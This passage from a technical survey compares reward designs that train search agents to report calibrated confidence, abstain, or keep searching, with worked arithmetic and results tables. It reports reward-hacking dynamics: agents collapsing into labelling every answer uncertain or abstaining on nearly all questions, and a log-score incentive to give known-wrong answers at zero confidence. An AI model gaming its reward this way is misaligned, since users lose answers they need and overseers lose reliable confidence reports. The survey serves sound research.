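Xuan and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC. They did not report how many searches the models made, what they searched for, or when they stopped, so the study shows that the models reported their confidence better but not that they sought evidence better.

The searches may well have changed, since GRPO also updates how the model writes queries. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 61.1% to 69.3%, and more searching, better queries and closer reading could all have contributed. Xu et al. point out that a reward for the whole rollout can change the intermediate steps as well as the answer, and they ask researchers to say which actions receive credit.

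In theory, a calibration reward such as RLCR's can favour gathering more evidence even when the answer won't change. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, and another search would leave the model either 90% or 30% sure of it, with equal probability. If the model keeps the answer in either case, its average accuracy is still 60%, so a reward for correctness alone gives it no reason to search. If the model reports its confidence accurately, its expected reward under RLCR is p², where p is the probability that the answer is right. This averages 0.45 with the search and 0.36 without it.

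In one example from the paper, a question about Bombay, the agent trained with the margin-separated reward searched again because the first results left the date unclear, while Search-R1 stopped after one query. The agent then gave the same answer as Search-R1, 6 March 1996, with a confidence of 0%. Because the passages conflicted, an intermediate confidence would have been more accurate.

### Deliberative Searcher

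Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Searcher*, reward a simpler kind of calibration. Their agent sees the titles and first 50 characters of the documents that a search returns, chooses which to read in full, and states a confidence from 0 to 10 after each step. Only the final confidence affects the reward. For a rollout in the correct format, this is

$$0.1 + 0.9\,c + \lambda\,m,$$

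where c is again 1 for a right answer. The last term uses m, which is 1 if the agent is right with a confidence of at least 5, or wrong with a confidence below 5. Otherwise m is 0. A confidence of 5 therefore earns the same as a 10, and the number works as a label, "certain" or "uncertain".

The developer sets a target of 90% for how often the label should match the outcome. The algorithm raises the weight λ when the agent is below this target and lowers λ when the agent is above it. With a constant weight of 0.1, the agent collapsed after about 100 updates into calling every answer uncertain. If an agent is usually wrong, that label matches the outcome most of the time.

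Yin and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter agent on three multi-hop question sets and two sets of harder questions that require live Google searches. They report that 2% of its answers were confident errors, compared with 48% for the model they started from. The reduction they report, from 54% to 2%, uses a different agent, R1-Searcher, as the baseline. Readers can calculate how many of every 100 answers had each of the four outcomes from the reported averages for accuracy, confident errors and matching labels.

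| Agent | Right, certain | Right, uncertain | Wrong, certain | Wrong, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 7B | 21 | 0 | 48 | 31 |
| R1-Searcher, 7B | 34 | 0 | 54 | 12 |
| Deliberative Searcher, 7B | 12 | 23 | 2 | 63 |
| Deliberative Searcher, 72B | 32 | 16 | 9 | 43 |

The small agent is right about 86% of the time when it marks an answer as certain, compared with 39% for R1-Searcher, so the reduction in confident errors is real. But the agent marks only 14% of its answers as certain, and it marks about two thirds of its right answers as uncertain. An agent could avoid confident errors entirely by marking every answer as uncertain. The 72-billion-parameter agent strikes a more useful balance, since it marks only a third of its right answers as uncertain.

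The team also used the confidence scores to combine several attempts at a question. For the 72-billion-parameter agent, voting over four attempts weighted by confidence was as accurate (61.1%) as voting over sixteen attempts weighted equally.

Yin and colleagues don't report numbers of searches either, but they gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter model the documents that the trained agent had retrieved. The untrained model answered 34% of the multi-hop questions correctly with these documents, compared with an average of 26% when it ran its own searches. This suggests that the trained agent had learned to find better documents, though there was no such gain on the live web questions. The paper has no agent trained for correctness alone, so the improvement could come entirely from the reward for correct answers. With the same documents, the untrained model also made confident errors on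 41% of the multi-hop questions, against 5% for the trained agent, so the improvement in reported confidence didn't depend on better evidence.

### When a good score is a bad reward

A proper score is designed for judging forecasts of events that the forecaster doesn't control. Raghu and colleagues prove that their score favours honest probabilities when the agent's policy, its way of acting, stays fixed. But reinforcement learning changes the policy, so an agent in training can improve its score either by predicting its success more accurately or by making its success easier to predict.

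Under the Brier score alone, a model does as well by giving answers it knows are wrong as by giving answers it knows are right. If it honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0 both when p is 1 and when p is 0. RLCR breaks this symmetry by adding a reward for a right answer, but this works only because the Brier score can never exceed 1. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, which is also proper, has no such limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an honest model with an even chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would do better to give an answer it knew to be wrong, state zero confidence, and get 0.

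The way a method measures confidence can cause the same problem. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) defines a rollout's confidence as the share of other rollouts that agree with its answer. If every rollout in a group gives a different answer and one is right, they all have zero confidence. That is the ideal value for the wrong answers but the worst for the right one, so GRPO makes the right answer less likely. The paper therefore adds a separate reward of 1 for being correct.

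## BAPO: rewarding an admission of ignorance

When an agent states its confidence, users must decide what to do with a doubtful answer. Developers can instead train the agent to withhold that answer. *BAPO* (Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization; Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) rewards a search agent for saying "I don't know", but only on questions that seem beyond its ability. A BAPO agent can search before abstaining, whereas MASH got abstentions by taking the search engine away.

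### Why guessing never loses

Under a reward such as exact match, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods after training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

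The incentive also affects how developers compare models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These nine rank a model that abstains when unsure below an otherwise identical model that guesses. A search tool reduces the number of questions a model has to guess at, but guessing is still the best policy whenever the search fails.

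A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer loses w points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is better than abstaining when

$$p - w(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. To raise the required chance of being right to a threshold t, the penalty must be t/(1 − t), which is 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, which contradicts its own formula.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, so that the same model can answer more readily on some tests than on others. Unlike with the confidence rewards, the model doesn't have to state a number, only choose correctly between answering and abstaining.

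### TruthRL: a penalty for being wrong

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models with this kind of reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained on the CRAG question set and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table shows the averages with retrieval, where the model works from documents supplied with the question and does not run its own searches.

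| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right-or-not reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-not reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way reward | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

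Rewarding only right answers nearly eliminated abstention. Compared with that training, the three-way reward cut Llama's rate of wrong answers by 28.9 points and its rate of right answers by 7.8. About a fifth of the added abstentions therefore replaced right answers. Abstaining would stop being worthwhile only if that share reached half.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, only their relative spacing matters. A reward of +0.5 for abstaining has the same effect as leaving it at 0 and raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 3, which gives a threshold of 75%. The next table shows the results for Llama on CRAG.

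| Reward for abstaining | Threshold it implies | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The paper concludes that a reward of 0 is best, but it scores the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is exactly what this neutral reward trains them to maximize. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the +0.5 version would score highest.

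The three-way reward can also train a model to abstain when it is close to finding an answer. In a group with four abstentions, three wrong answers and one right one, the mean reward is −0.25, so GRPO makes abstaining more likely even though one rollout solved the question. That is sensible if the model's abilities are fixed, but an agent that is still learning to search might soon succeed more often.

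### How a search tool affects abstention

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without a search tool. About half of their 1,188 questions have an answer, and the rest are of three unanswerable types:

- Answer unknown, such as who won the 2030 World Cup.
- False premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay.
- Underspecified context, such as what the capital of Georgia is, when the user could mean the country or the American state.

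The team matched these with answerable questions of similar length and meaning, such as how many cubs a tiger has, so a model can't tell the two kinds apart by topic.

Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, a relative gain of 24.0%, but lowered the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%, a relative loss of 12.8%. Much of this loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell by about 2.5 points on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Models did worst by far on underspecified questions, correctly abstaining on 27.7% without search and 22.0% with it.

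Xie and colleagues measure over-searching by the resources used for each correct response, and they count a correct abstention as correct. If a model generates g tokens, reads x tokens and makes s searches on a question, the measure is

$$\text{tokens per correctness} = \frac{\text{sum of } (g + 0.25x + 500s)}{\text{number of correct responses}}.$$

The weights reflect typical commercial prices. A question on which the model writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice costs 1,700. If the model is right on half of such questions, each correct response costs 3,400. Search doubled the nine models' average cost per correct response from 382 to 765. Given how often they were correct, this works out at about 450 per question. That is less than the price of one search, so the models must not have searched on many questions.

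More searching can still make results worse. When the team raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 searches, its accuracy peaked at around seven searches. Its abstentions became less reliable, and its cost per correct response kept rising.

### How BAPO finds the agent's limits

The over-searching study compared finished models, so it doesn't show what training contributes. Liu and colleagues instead compared Qwen2.5-7B with ReSearch, an agent that another team had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. Liu's team prompted both models to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. On 80 questions, ReSearch was right more often than the original model (51% against 41%) but abstained less often (4% against 19%).

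BAPO adds a reward for abstaining in three steps:

1. The agent attempts each training question in eight rollouts, with up to three searches in each.
2. Each answer earns a reward between 0 and 1 for its overlap with the reference answer. A badly formatted rollout earns −1.
3. If no rollout is right, BAPO treats the question as beyond the agent and gives every abstention 0.5. If any rollout is right, abstentions earn nothing extra.

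Suppose two rollouts abstain and six give wrong answers that earn 0. The abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers get −0.58, so the agent becomes more likely to abstain on this question. If one of the six answers is right instead, it gets +2.65, while the abstentions and the five wrong answers each get −0.38, so the agent becomes less likely to abstain.

Eight rollouts are only a rough test of what an agent can do. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, six attempts all fail 53% of the time. *REIN* (2026), which estimates a model's limits in a similar way, notes that the result depends on the current model, the group size and how the model generates text. The result does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

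The test also depends on how many rollouts attempt the question, so abstaining becomes more attractive as the agent abstains more. If n of the other seven rollouts attempt it, each with a chance p of being right, an abstention earns 0.5(1 − p)ⁿ on average and an attempt earns p. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, attempting is better when p is above about 15% if all seven others attempt the question, but only when p is above 50% if none do.

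Liu and colleagues saw this danger in a pilot run. With the reward active from the start, the agent resorted to saying "I don't know" to hard questions, and its accuracy improved less than under the ordinary reward. BAPO therefore suspends the reward early in training, while the agent learns to search, unless abstentions fall below 5% of responses. This exception is meant to keep the agent from ceasing to abstain altogether.

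The reward applies in full once accuracy on a separate set of questions has stopped improving for five updates. From then on, BAPO also runs up to two more rounds of rollouts for any question on which no rollout answered correctly or abstained. In the 14-billion-parameter agent, abstentions fell from 20% to 5% over the first 60 updates and later rose to more than 25%.

The later phase has one exception. BAPO withholds the reward for abstaining if the eight rollouts give at least four different answers, because the team takes variety as a sign that the agent is still exploring. But variety can also mean that the agent is guessing. A model that gives a different birthday each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did, is a good candidate for learning to abstain, but this rule would not reward it for doing so.

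### Accuracy, reliability and ablations

The team trained on 5,000 multi-hop questions and tested on 725 from four sets. In the next table, precision is the share of answered questions that the agent gets right. The figures are averages over the four sets for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that invites abstention | 39.1% | 47.1% | 45.4% |
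| Imitation of the model's own right answers and abstentions | 21.7% | 52.2% | 33.0% |
| GRPO for correct answers | 51.7% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| BAPO | 50.5% | 57.8% | 56.7% |

Reliability is a weighted average of precision and accuracy. If ρ is the share of questions on which the agent abstains, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{reliability} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 + \rho).$$

At BAPO's accuracy and abstention rate, this score favours abstaining when the chance of being right is below about 44%. It therefore resembles a penalty of slightly less than 1 for each wrong answer.

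The paper reports that, compared with GRPO, BAPO raised reliability by 9.7% (5.0 points) and lowered accuracy by 2.2% (1.1 points). Per 100 questions, BAPO gave about 12 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer. With 725 test questions, the accuracy loss could easily be chance, but the drop in wrong answers is too large to dismiss. The 3-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter agents showed the same pattern, with accuracy losses of 0.3 and 2.6 points.

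Liu and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method on the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Accuracy | Abstained | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BAPO | 44.8% | 16.8% | 51.3% |
| No exception for varied answers | 43.3% | 20.4% | 50.1% |
| No exception and no early suspension | 37.8% | 35.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6% | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| No reward for abstaining at any time in the first phase | 40.7% | 0.0% | 40.7% |

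Rewarding every abstention reduced accuracy the most, so BAPO's check for whether another rollout succeeded is important. The last row shows why the early suspension of the reward can't be complete. The agent stopped abstaining, so the later reward had no abstentions to reinforce.

That row is also a reason for caution about the smaller differences. An agent that never abstains gets almost the same training signal as it would under ordinary GRPO, which reached 45.1% accuracy on this model, so the 4.4-point gap between the two may be mostly variation between runs. If so, the 1.2-point gain in reliability from the exception for varied answers is weak evidence that the exception helps. The case for protecting early exploration is stronger, and *KARL* (2026) likewise has one training stage for learning to answer and a later one for learning when to abstain.

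### AWA-RL: a separate reward for each question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, estimate the agent's limits before they train it to abstain. Their method, AWA-RL, first measures the probability p that an agent without abstention training answers each question correctly. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention starts with a reward of

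$$1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. The method treats any p below 0.05 as 0.05. On a question with p = 0.20, abstaining earns 0.80 when γ is 1 and about 0.28 when γ is 0.2. Lowering γ in this way moves the point at which answering and abstaining earn the same from p = 0.50 to about 0.25.

A second term adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, lowering it when the agent abstains more often than the estimates predict and raising it when the agent abstains less often.

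Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that had first been trained to imitate 5,000 rollouts from a stronger model. The table gives averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Precision | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 55.9% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 64.9% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 74.7% | 44.1% |
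| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 66.2% | 19.2% |

AWA-RL was more accurate and more precise than the fixed reward of 0.2. A developer who cares mainly about precision might still prefer a fixed reward of 0.8, or AWA-RL with γ at 1, which reached 73.8% precision and 45.8% accuracy.

Without the imitation stage, even a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions. In principle, with a reward that small, the agent should abstain only when its answer has less than a 5% chance of being right. GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group probably explains the collapse. In a group of 16 with 15 wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of +3.87 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. AWA-RL avoided the collapse, but its best version without imitation reached 45.9% accuracy, compared with 49.3% when abstention earned nothing.

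BAPO's estimate of the agent's limits is updated during training but relies on a few rollouts. AWA-RL makes its estimate for each question before this training, so the estimate doesn't change if the agent learns to solve the question. TruthRL offers some evidence that fixed estimates can hurt. Wei and colleagues labelled questions as beyond the model if it had failed all 256 attempts before training, and rewarded abstention on those questions. Average truthfulness fell from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to the fixed labels.

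*KbSD* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a reward for the final response provides little information about the reasoning behind it. A copy of the model receives hints about whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved pages are any good. The original model then learns to reproduce the copy's reasoning without the hints. This provides guidance on every token, but the paper leaves for future work the link between knowing one's limits and deciding how much to search.

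### Does the agent stop searching too soon?

BAPO gives an abstention the same 0.5 after one search as after three, so the reward itself doesn't encourage the agent to search more before giving up. The only incentive to do so comes from other rollouts, because an early abstention earns nothing extra if one of them searches longer and finds the answer. If all of them stop early and none finds the answer, BAPO treats the question as too hard.

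An example in the paper illustrates the problem. The agents were asked where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. The agent trained only for correct answers searched three times, wrongly concluded that Ralph Pappier had directed the film, and answered Shanghai. The BAPO agent searched once, found only films with similar titles, and said "I don't know". Liu and colleagues present this as a success, and abstaining was certainly better than naming the wrong director. But the BAPO agent left two searches unused and didn't try another wording or the film's Spanish title.

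An agent trained to abstain can still search persistently. In one AWA-RL example, the agent searched six times for the total length of the highways in a Chinese city. It considered estimating the length from road density, decided the estimate would be unreliable, and abstained. AWA-RL also rewards the agent for citing documents that cover the facts needed for the answer, which gives it a reason to keep searching that doesn't depend on the reward for abstaining.

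Neither paper reports the average number of searches, so these examples can't show which behaviour is typical. BAPO's small loss of accuracy suggests that the agent still searches properly on most questions it can solve. A similar agent trained only for correct answers failed on 76.7% of the questions that the 7-billion-parameter BAPO agent declined, even with five tries at each. It answered the other 23.3% correctly at least once, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Making the BAPO agent use its remaining searches after each abstention would show how many of these answers it missed by stopping early.

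## Verifiable beliefs: rewarding the choice to keep looking

BAPO gives the same reward for abstaining after one search as after three, because the reward doesn't measure whether the agent has searched enough. Measuring that requires knowing how strongly the evidence so far supports each possible answer. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) train agents in simulated games with known rules linking the hidden answer to every observation, so the simulator can compute the exact posterior over answers after each step. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), rewards the agent for continuing while the posterior leaves several answers open, and for answering once it leaves only one.

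### Two cups left

In one of the games, the agent looks at pictures of a table and must find which of four cups hides a red cylinder. It has lifted cup 1, which hid a green cylinder, and cup 3, which was empty. The red cylinder is now equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. RLVB gives the agent 0.00 for lifting either cup and −7.42 for naming either one, even if the cylinder is under the cup it names. An outcome reward would give the guess 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

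The scores come from a "teacher", which is a calculation on the exact posterior and not another language model. The teacher values an answer at the logarithm of its chance of being right, less a small charge for each turn taken. It values a lift at the average value of the positions that the lift could lead to. With two cups left, naming one is worth log(1/2) = −0.69. Lifting one settles the question whatever is under it, so it leads to a certain answer one turn later and is worth only the charge for that turn, about −0.02. The teacher then answers with probability

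$$p_{ans} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{V_{answer} - V_{step}}{\tau}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and a small τ makes the teacher favour the better option more strongly. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would have taken the same action. A τ of 0.1 reproduces the published score. The difference in value is −0.67, which becomes −6.73 after division by τ, and the teacher splits its small chance of answering between two equally good cups, which takes off another 0.69.

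The full formula also includes how often the agent's answers match the evidence. If the agent often misreads what it has seen, answering is worth less and the teacher calls for more evidence.

An outcome reward can still favour looking, because rollouts that lift another cup before answering should be right more often than those that guess. But this signal disappears if the model reads the pictures so badly that lifting a cup doesn't make it more accurate, or if every rollout fails.

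RLVB avoids both problems by comparing single turns instead of whole rollouts. At one point in a game, the agent writes several alternative next turns, and each is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the others. If three of four turns name a cup and one lifts a cup, the lift gets a weight of +7.42 and the others get −2.47 each. This works even if the agent doesn't win the game. The trainer sometimes plays the teacher's action instead of the agent's and begins some games with random steps, so that the agent reaches positions a hasty agent would seldom see.

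Before each action, the agent also writes a belief line, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The reward does not depend on this line, but the update still affects it, because the update makes the whole turn, including the reasoning and the belief line, more or less likely.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Sin and colleagues trained three models that read both images and text, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Qwen3.5-4B, and tested them on three benchmarks:

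- HiddenGames has seven tasks, including the cups, Minesweeper and a search for a key in a set of rooms. The agents trained on these tasks and took the test on 756 new games.
- Pro-Worlds has 15 visual puzzles in which the agent moves a small window over a large picture, up to 35 times, and then picks one of eight or ten answers. No agent trained on it.
- RoboQuest has ten household tasks in simulated kitchens, such as finding the odd parcel by weighing. No agent trained on it either, and it has no exact posterior.

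The next table shows the reported accuracy averaged over the three models. The judge in the second-to-last row is a language model that sees the hidden answer and scores the agent's stated beliefs at every turn.

| Agent | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% |
| Untrained, with belief line | 28.8% | 20.9% | 38.4% |
| Imitation of the teacher | 28.4% | 17.1% | 38.4% |
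| GRPO, outcome reward | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% |
| PPO, outcome reward | 24.4% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO, outcome reward and judge | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% |
| RLVB | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% |

RLVB improved on the untrained model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 percentage points on average. Training on the outcome reward lowered average accuracy, by 1.0 point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO. Most of that loss came from the unfamiliar benchmarks. On the games used in training, accuracy rose about two points with GRPO and barely changed with PPO.

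The outcome-trained agents had little chance to learn. Training lasted at most 50 updates, compared with 400 for MASH, and by the end between 19% and 53% of the GRPO groups contained no successful game and so gave no training signal. Longer training or easier games might have helped. The GRPO agents also wrote no belief line. Adding the line to an untrained model improved it by 3.8 points, so the line probably explains only a small part of RLVB's 18.1-point lead over GRPO, but the paper includes no agent that wrote belief lines and trained on the outcome reward alone to test this.

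The agent with a judge is a stronger baseline. RLVB scored 9.3 points higher on average and scored lower only with Qwen3.5-4B on RoboQuest. The judge has the same weakness as the outcome reward, because it checks beliefs against the truth rather than the evidence. With two cups left, a claim that the cylinder is under cup 4 gets full marks if it happens to be true, while the justified claim "cup 2 or cup 4" gets half marks. The judge also made training use more compute. On Qwen3.5-4B, training with the judge took 120 GPU-hours and about 12,600 judge calls, compared with 74 GPU-hours for RLVB.

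### Answering with enough evidence

Sin and colleagues count the evidence as sufficient when the most probable answer has a posterior of at least 0.95. On RoboQuest, where they can't compute a posterior, they count it as sufficient when the agent has met every requirement listed for the task. The untrained models answered with sufficient evidence in 8% of episodes on HiddenGames, 0.4% on Pro-Worlds and 36% on RoboQuest. After RLVB, these figures were 51%, 12% and 74%.

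To find out how much this mattered, the team grouped answers by the strength of the evidence behind them. Write f(e) for the share of episodes that end at evidence level e and a(e) for the accuracy of those answers. The gain of the trained agent M over the untrained model B then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_e (f_M - f_B)\,\bar{a} \;+\; \sum_e (a_M - a_B)\,\bar{f},$$

where the bars mark averages of the two agents. The first part is the gain from answering at higher levels of evidence, and the second is the gain from answering better at the same level.

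| Benchmark | More evidence | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | +26.7 | −8.5 |
| Pro-Worlds | +15.8 | −2.8 |
| RoboQuest | +31.8 | +0.3 |

The whole gain came from having more evidence. At a given level of evidence, the trained agent was no more accurate than the untrained one, and on HiddenGames it was less accurate. Because the trained agent gathered sufficient evidence more often, it also had more chances to misread it, and wrong answers given with sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of all episodes to 10–15%. In a task of matching buttons to the lamps they light, the two Qwen3-VL models never gathered sufficient evidence before training. After training, each did so in 295 episodes, but they answered only 48% and 33% of those correctly.

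### What the agent learned

An agent could come to answer with more evidence by interpreting its observations better, choosing more revealing steps, or acting more consistently on what it already believes. Sin and colleagues could test each possibility using the belief lines and the exact posterior.

Training most clearly changed whether agents acted on their beliefs. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own line still named several answers, untrained models prompted to write the line answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. They often wrote that two cups were possible and then named one of them. The trained agents answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns.

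Training did not consistently make the beliefs more exact. On HiddenGames, the share of lines that named exactly the answers still possible rose from 47.8% to 60.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, mostly because fewer lines were unreadable, and fell for the other two models. On Pro-Worlds, it fell for all three. Some of the decline occurred because the trained agent plays on into later, harder positions. In positions that both agents reached with several answers still possible, the trained agent's lines were exact more often and named a single answer less often.

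The agent also did not learn to look in better places. On HiddenGames, the first step from a given set of positions raised the probability of the right answer by 15.6 points for the untrained models and 14.8 for the trained ones. On Pro-Worlds, the teacher gained 5.9 points per step and solved every puzzle, taking 14.7 moves on average. No agent, trained or untrained, gained more than 1.3 points per step, and the RLVB agents used about 29 to 34 of their 35 moves.

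The reward explains this well. A step that reveals nothing loses only about 0.2 compared with the best step, because it delays the teacher's plan by one turn, while answering early loses more than 7. The reward therefore strongly teaches the agent when to stop but teaches it almost nothing about where to look. When the team changed the reward to reject empty steps, the share of Qwen3.5-4B's steps that added evidence rose from 21.2% to 28.0% on HiddenGames but didn't change on Pro-Worlds.

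This imbalance also produces a milder version of over-searching. The RLVB agents ended 19% of HiddenGames episodes without an answer, compared with 7% before training. Almost all of these episodes were in Minesweeper, where the agents kept taking steps that gave them no new information. They had learned not to answer too early, but they had not learned to recognise when further steps were useless and give their best guess.

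### Rewarding the stated belief as well

Since the agent writes its beliefs down, a trainer could also reward it for writing accurate ones. Sin and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-VL-4B by adding a score for how well the belief line matched the posterior. On HiddenGames, the share of turns with an exact match rose from 39% to 57%, but task accuracy barely changed, at 35.9% against 35.3%. On RoboQuest, task accuracy fell from 55.5% to 45.8%.

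With the extra score, the agent relied too heavily on its own belief line. When the line named one answer but the evidence still allowed several, the agent answered 95% of the time on HiddenGames, compared with 44% without the extra score. Rewarding the belief line alone worked even worse, leaving accuracy on HiddenGames at the level of the untrained model with a belief line and lowering it on RoboQuest from 34.0% to 19.7%. In this experiment, the agent learned when to keep looking from a reward for that decision, even though the reward did not depend on the stated belief, and not from a reward for stating accurate beliefs.

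A simpler remedy, used in all of these tests, is to have the harness reject every first answer once and prompt the agent to check whether the evidence is sufficient. This raised the untrained models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest but by no more than 2 points on the other benchmarks. On the tabletop games, the models usually repeated their answer.

### ECHO: rewarding each question

RLVB mostly taught its agents when to stop. Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*, concentrate on what the agent asks. In their Clue Selector Game, a model has to identify a secret number by asking about its properties, such as its range or divisibility. Another language model answers truthfully. The program keeps the set C of numbers that fit all the answers so far, and most of the reward for a question is the share of candidates it eliminates:

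$$r = \frac{|C_t| - |C_{t+1}|}{|C_t|}.$$

With 100 candidates, asking whether the number is even earns a reward of 0.5. Asking later whether it is divisible by two earns 0, because the answer eliminates no more candidates.

ECHO scores the reply that the agent actually got, so its reward depends partly on luck. Asking whether the number is above 90 earns 0.9 if the reply is yes and 0.1 if it is no, which averages 0.18. Asking whether it is above 50 averages 0.5. Over many games the reward therefore favours the better question, but a single lucky reply can favour the worse one. RLVB avoids this noise because it scores an action before its result is known.

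ECHO compares each question with questions from other rollouts at the same turn. In the main comparison, GRPO used the same rewards but added them up over the game and gave every turn the same credit. The comparison therefore isolates the problem of equal credit across turns, which Search-R1 also has.

| Agent | Games solved | Questions that eliminated nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 8.0% | 38.6% |
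| Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, untrained on the game | 43.1% | 25.4% |

The large difference between ECHO and GRPO shows that where the credit goes matters, even when the total reward is the same. The 2.2-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be due to chance. Avoiding wasted questions doesn't explain success on its own, because a reference player that knew the secret and always chose the question that would eliminate the most candidates solved 86.2% of games even though 29.6% of its questions eliminated nothing.

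Nath and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on CRAFT, a building game in which the agent works from three partners' partial descriptions and can ask them for clarification. The model completed more structures than either of two larger Claude models. But the main reward in CRAFT was for progress on the building, so this result supports giving credit turn by turn and provides little evidence about rewarding information gain.

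### LOTAPO: deleting a search to see what it was worth

Both RLVB and ECHO need a list of possible answers. A trainer working with ordinary search questions has no such list, but does have the reference answer. Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, use it to estimate how much each search contributed. After a rollout, they replace one search and its results with a placeholder, leave everything else in place, and measure how much less likely the model now finds the reference answer. If S is the average log-probability of the words in that answer, the credit for search t is

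$$\Delta_t = S(\text{full context}) - S(\text{context without search } t).$$

Suppose the model gives each token of the answer a probability of 0.8 with the search and 0.2 without it. The search scores log 4, or about 1.39. A search that misled the model has a negative score. The trainer rescales these scores, drops any whose sign the rescaling reversed, and adds the rest to the usual credit for the final answer.

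Earlier methods such as IGPO measure the change just after each search, before the model has seen what comes next. Scoring the complete rollout can credit a search whose value became clear only later, but it can also undervalue one. In the fragrance example, the first search identified Britney Spears and the second found her birthplace. If the trainer deletes the first, the second still gives a birthplace, and the model may consider the right answer just as likely. The first search would then get little credit, although the second depended on it. Similarly, if two searches return the same fact, deleting either one changes little, so neither gets much credit. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for such interactions.

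On seven question sets, LOTAPO averaged 32.6% exact matches, compared with 27.3% for IGPO and 26.3% for the better version of Search-R1. Most of the gain depended on the rule about signs. Without it, LOTAPO scored 28.5%, only 1.2 points above IGPO. LOTAPO's advantage may also depend on a weak version of the Search-R1 baseline, because Jin and colleagues reported 32.5% for their own 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model on the same seven sets. Their training data and settings were different, so this comparison doesn't rule out a real gain from LOTAPO.

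LOTAPO's score can't replace the posterior in RLVB. It measures how much a search helped the model towards an answer the trainer knows is right, so a sensible query loses credit if it happens to return an outdated page. LOTAPO also doesn't score the final turn, so only the outcome reward teaches the agent when to stop.

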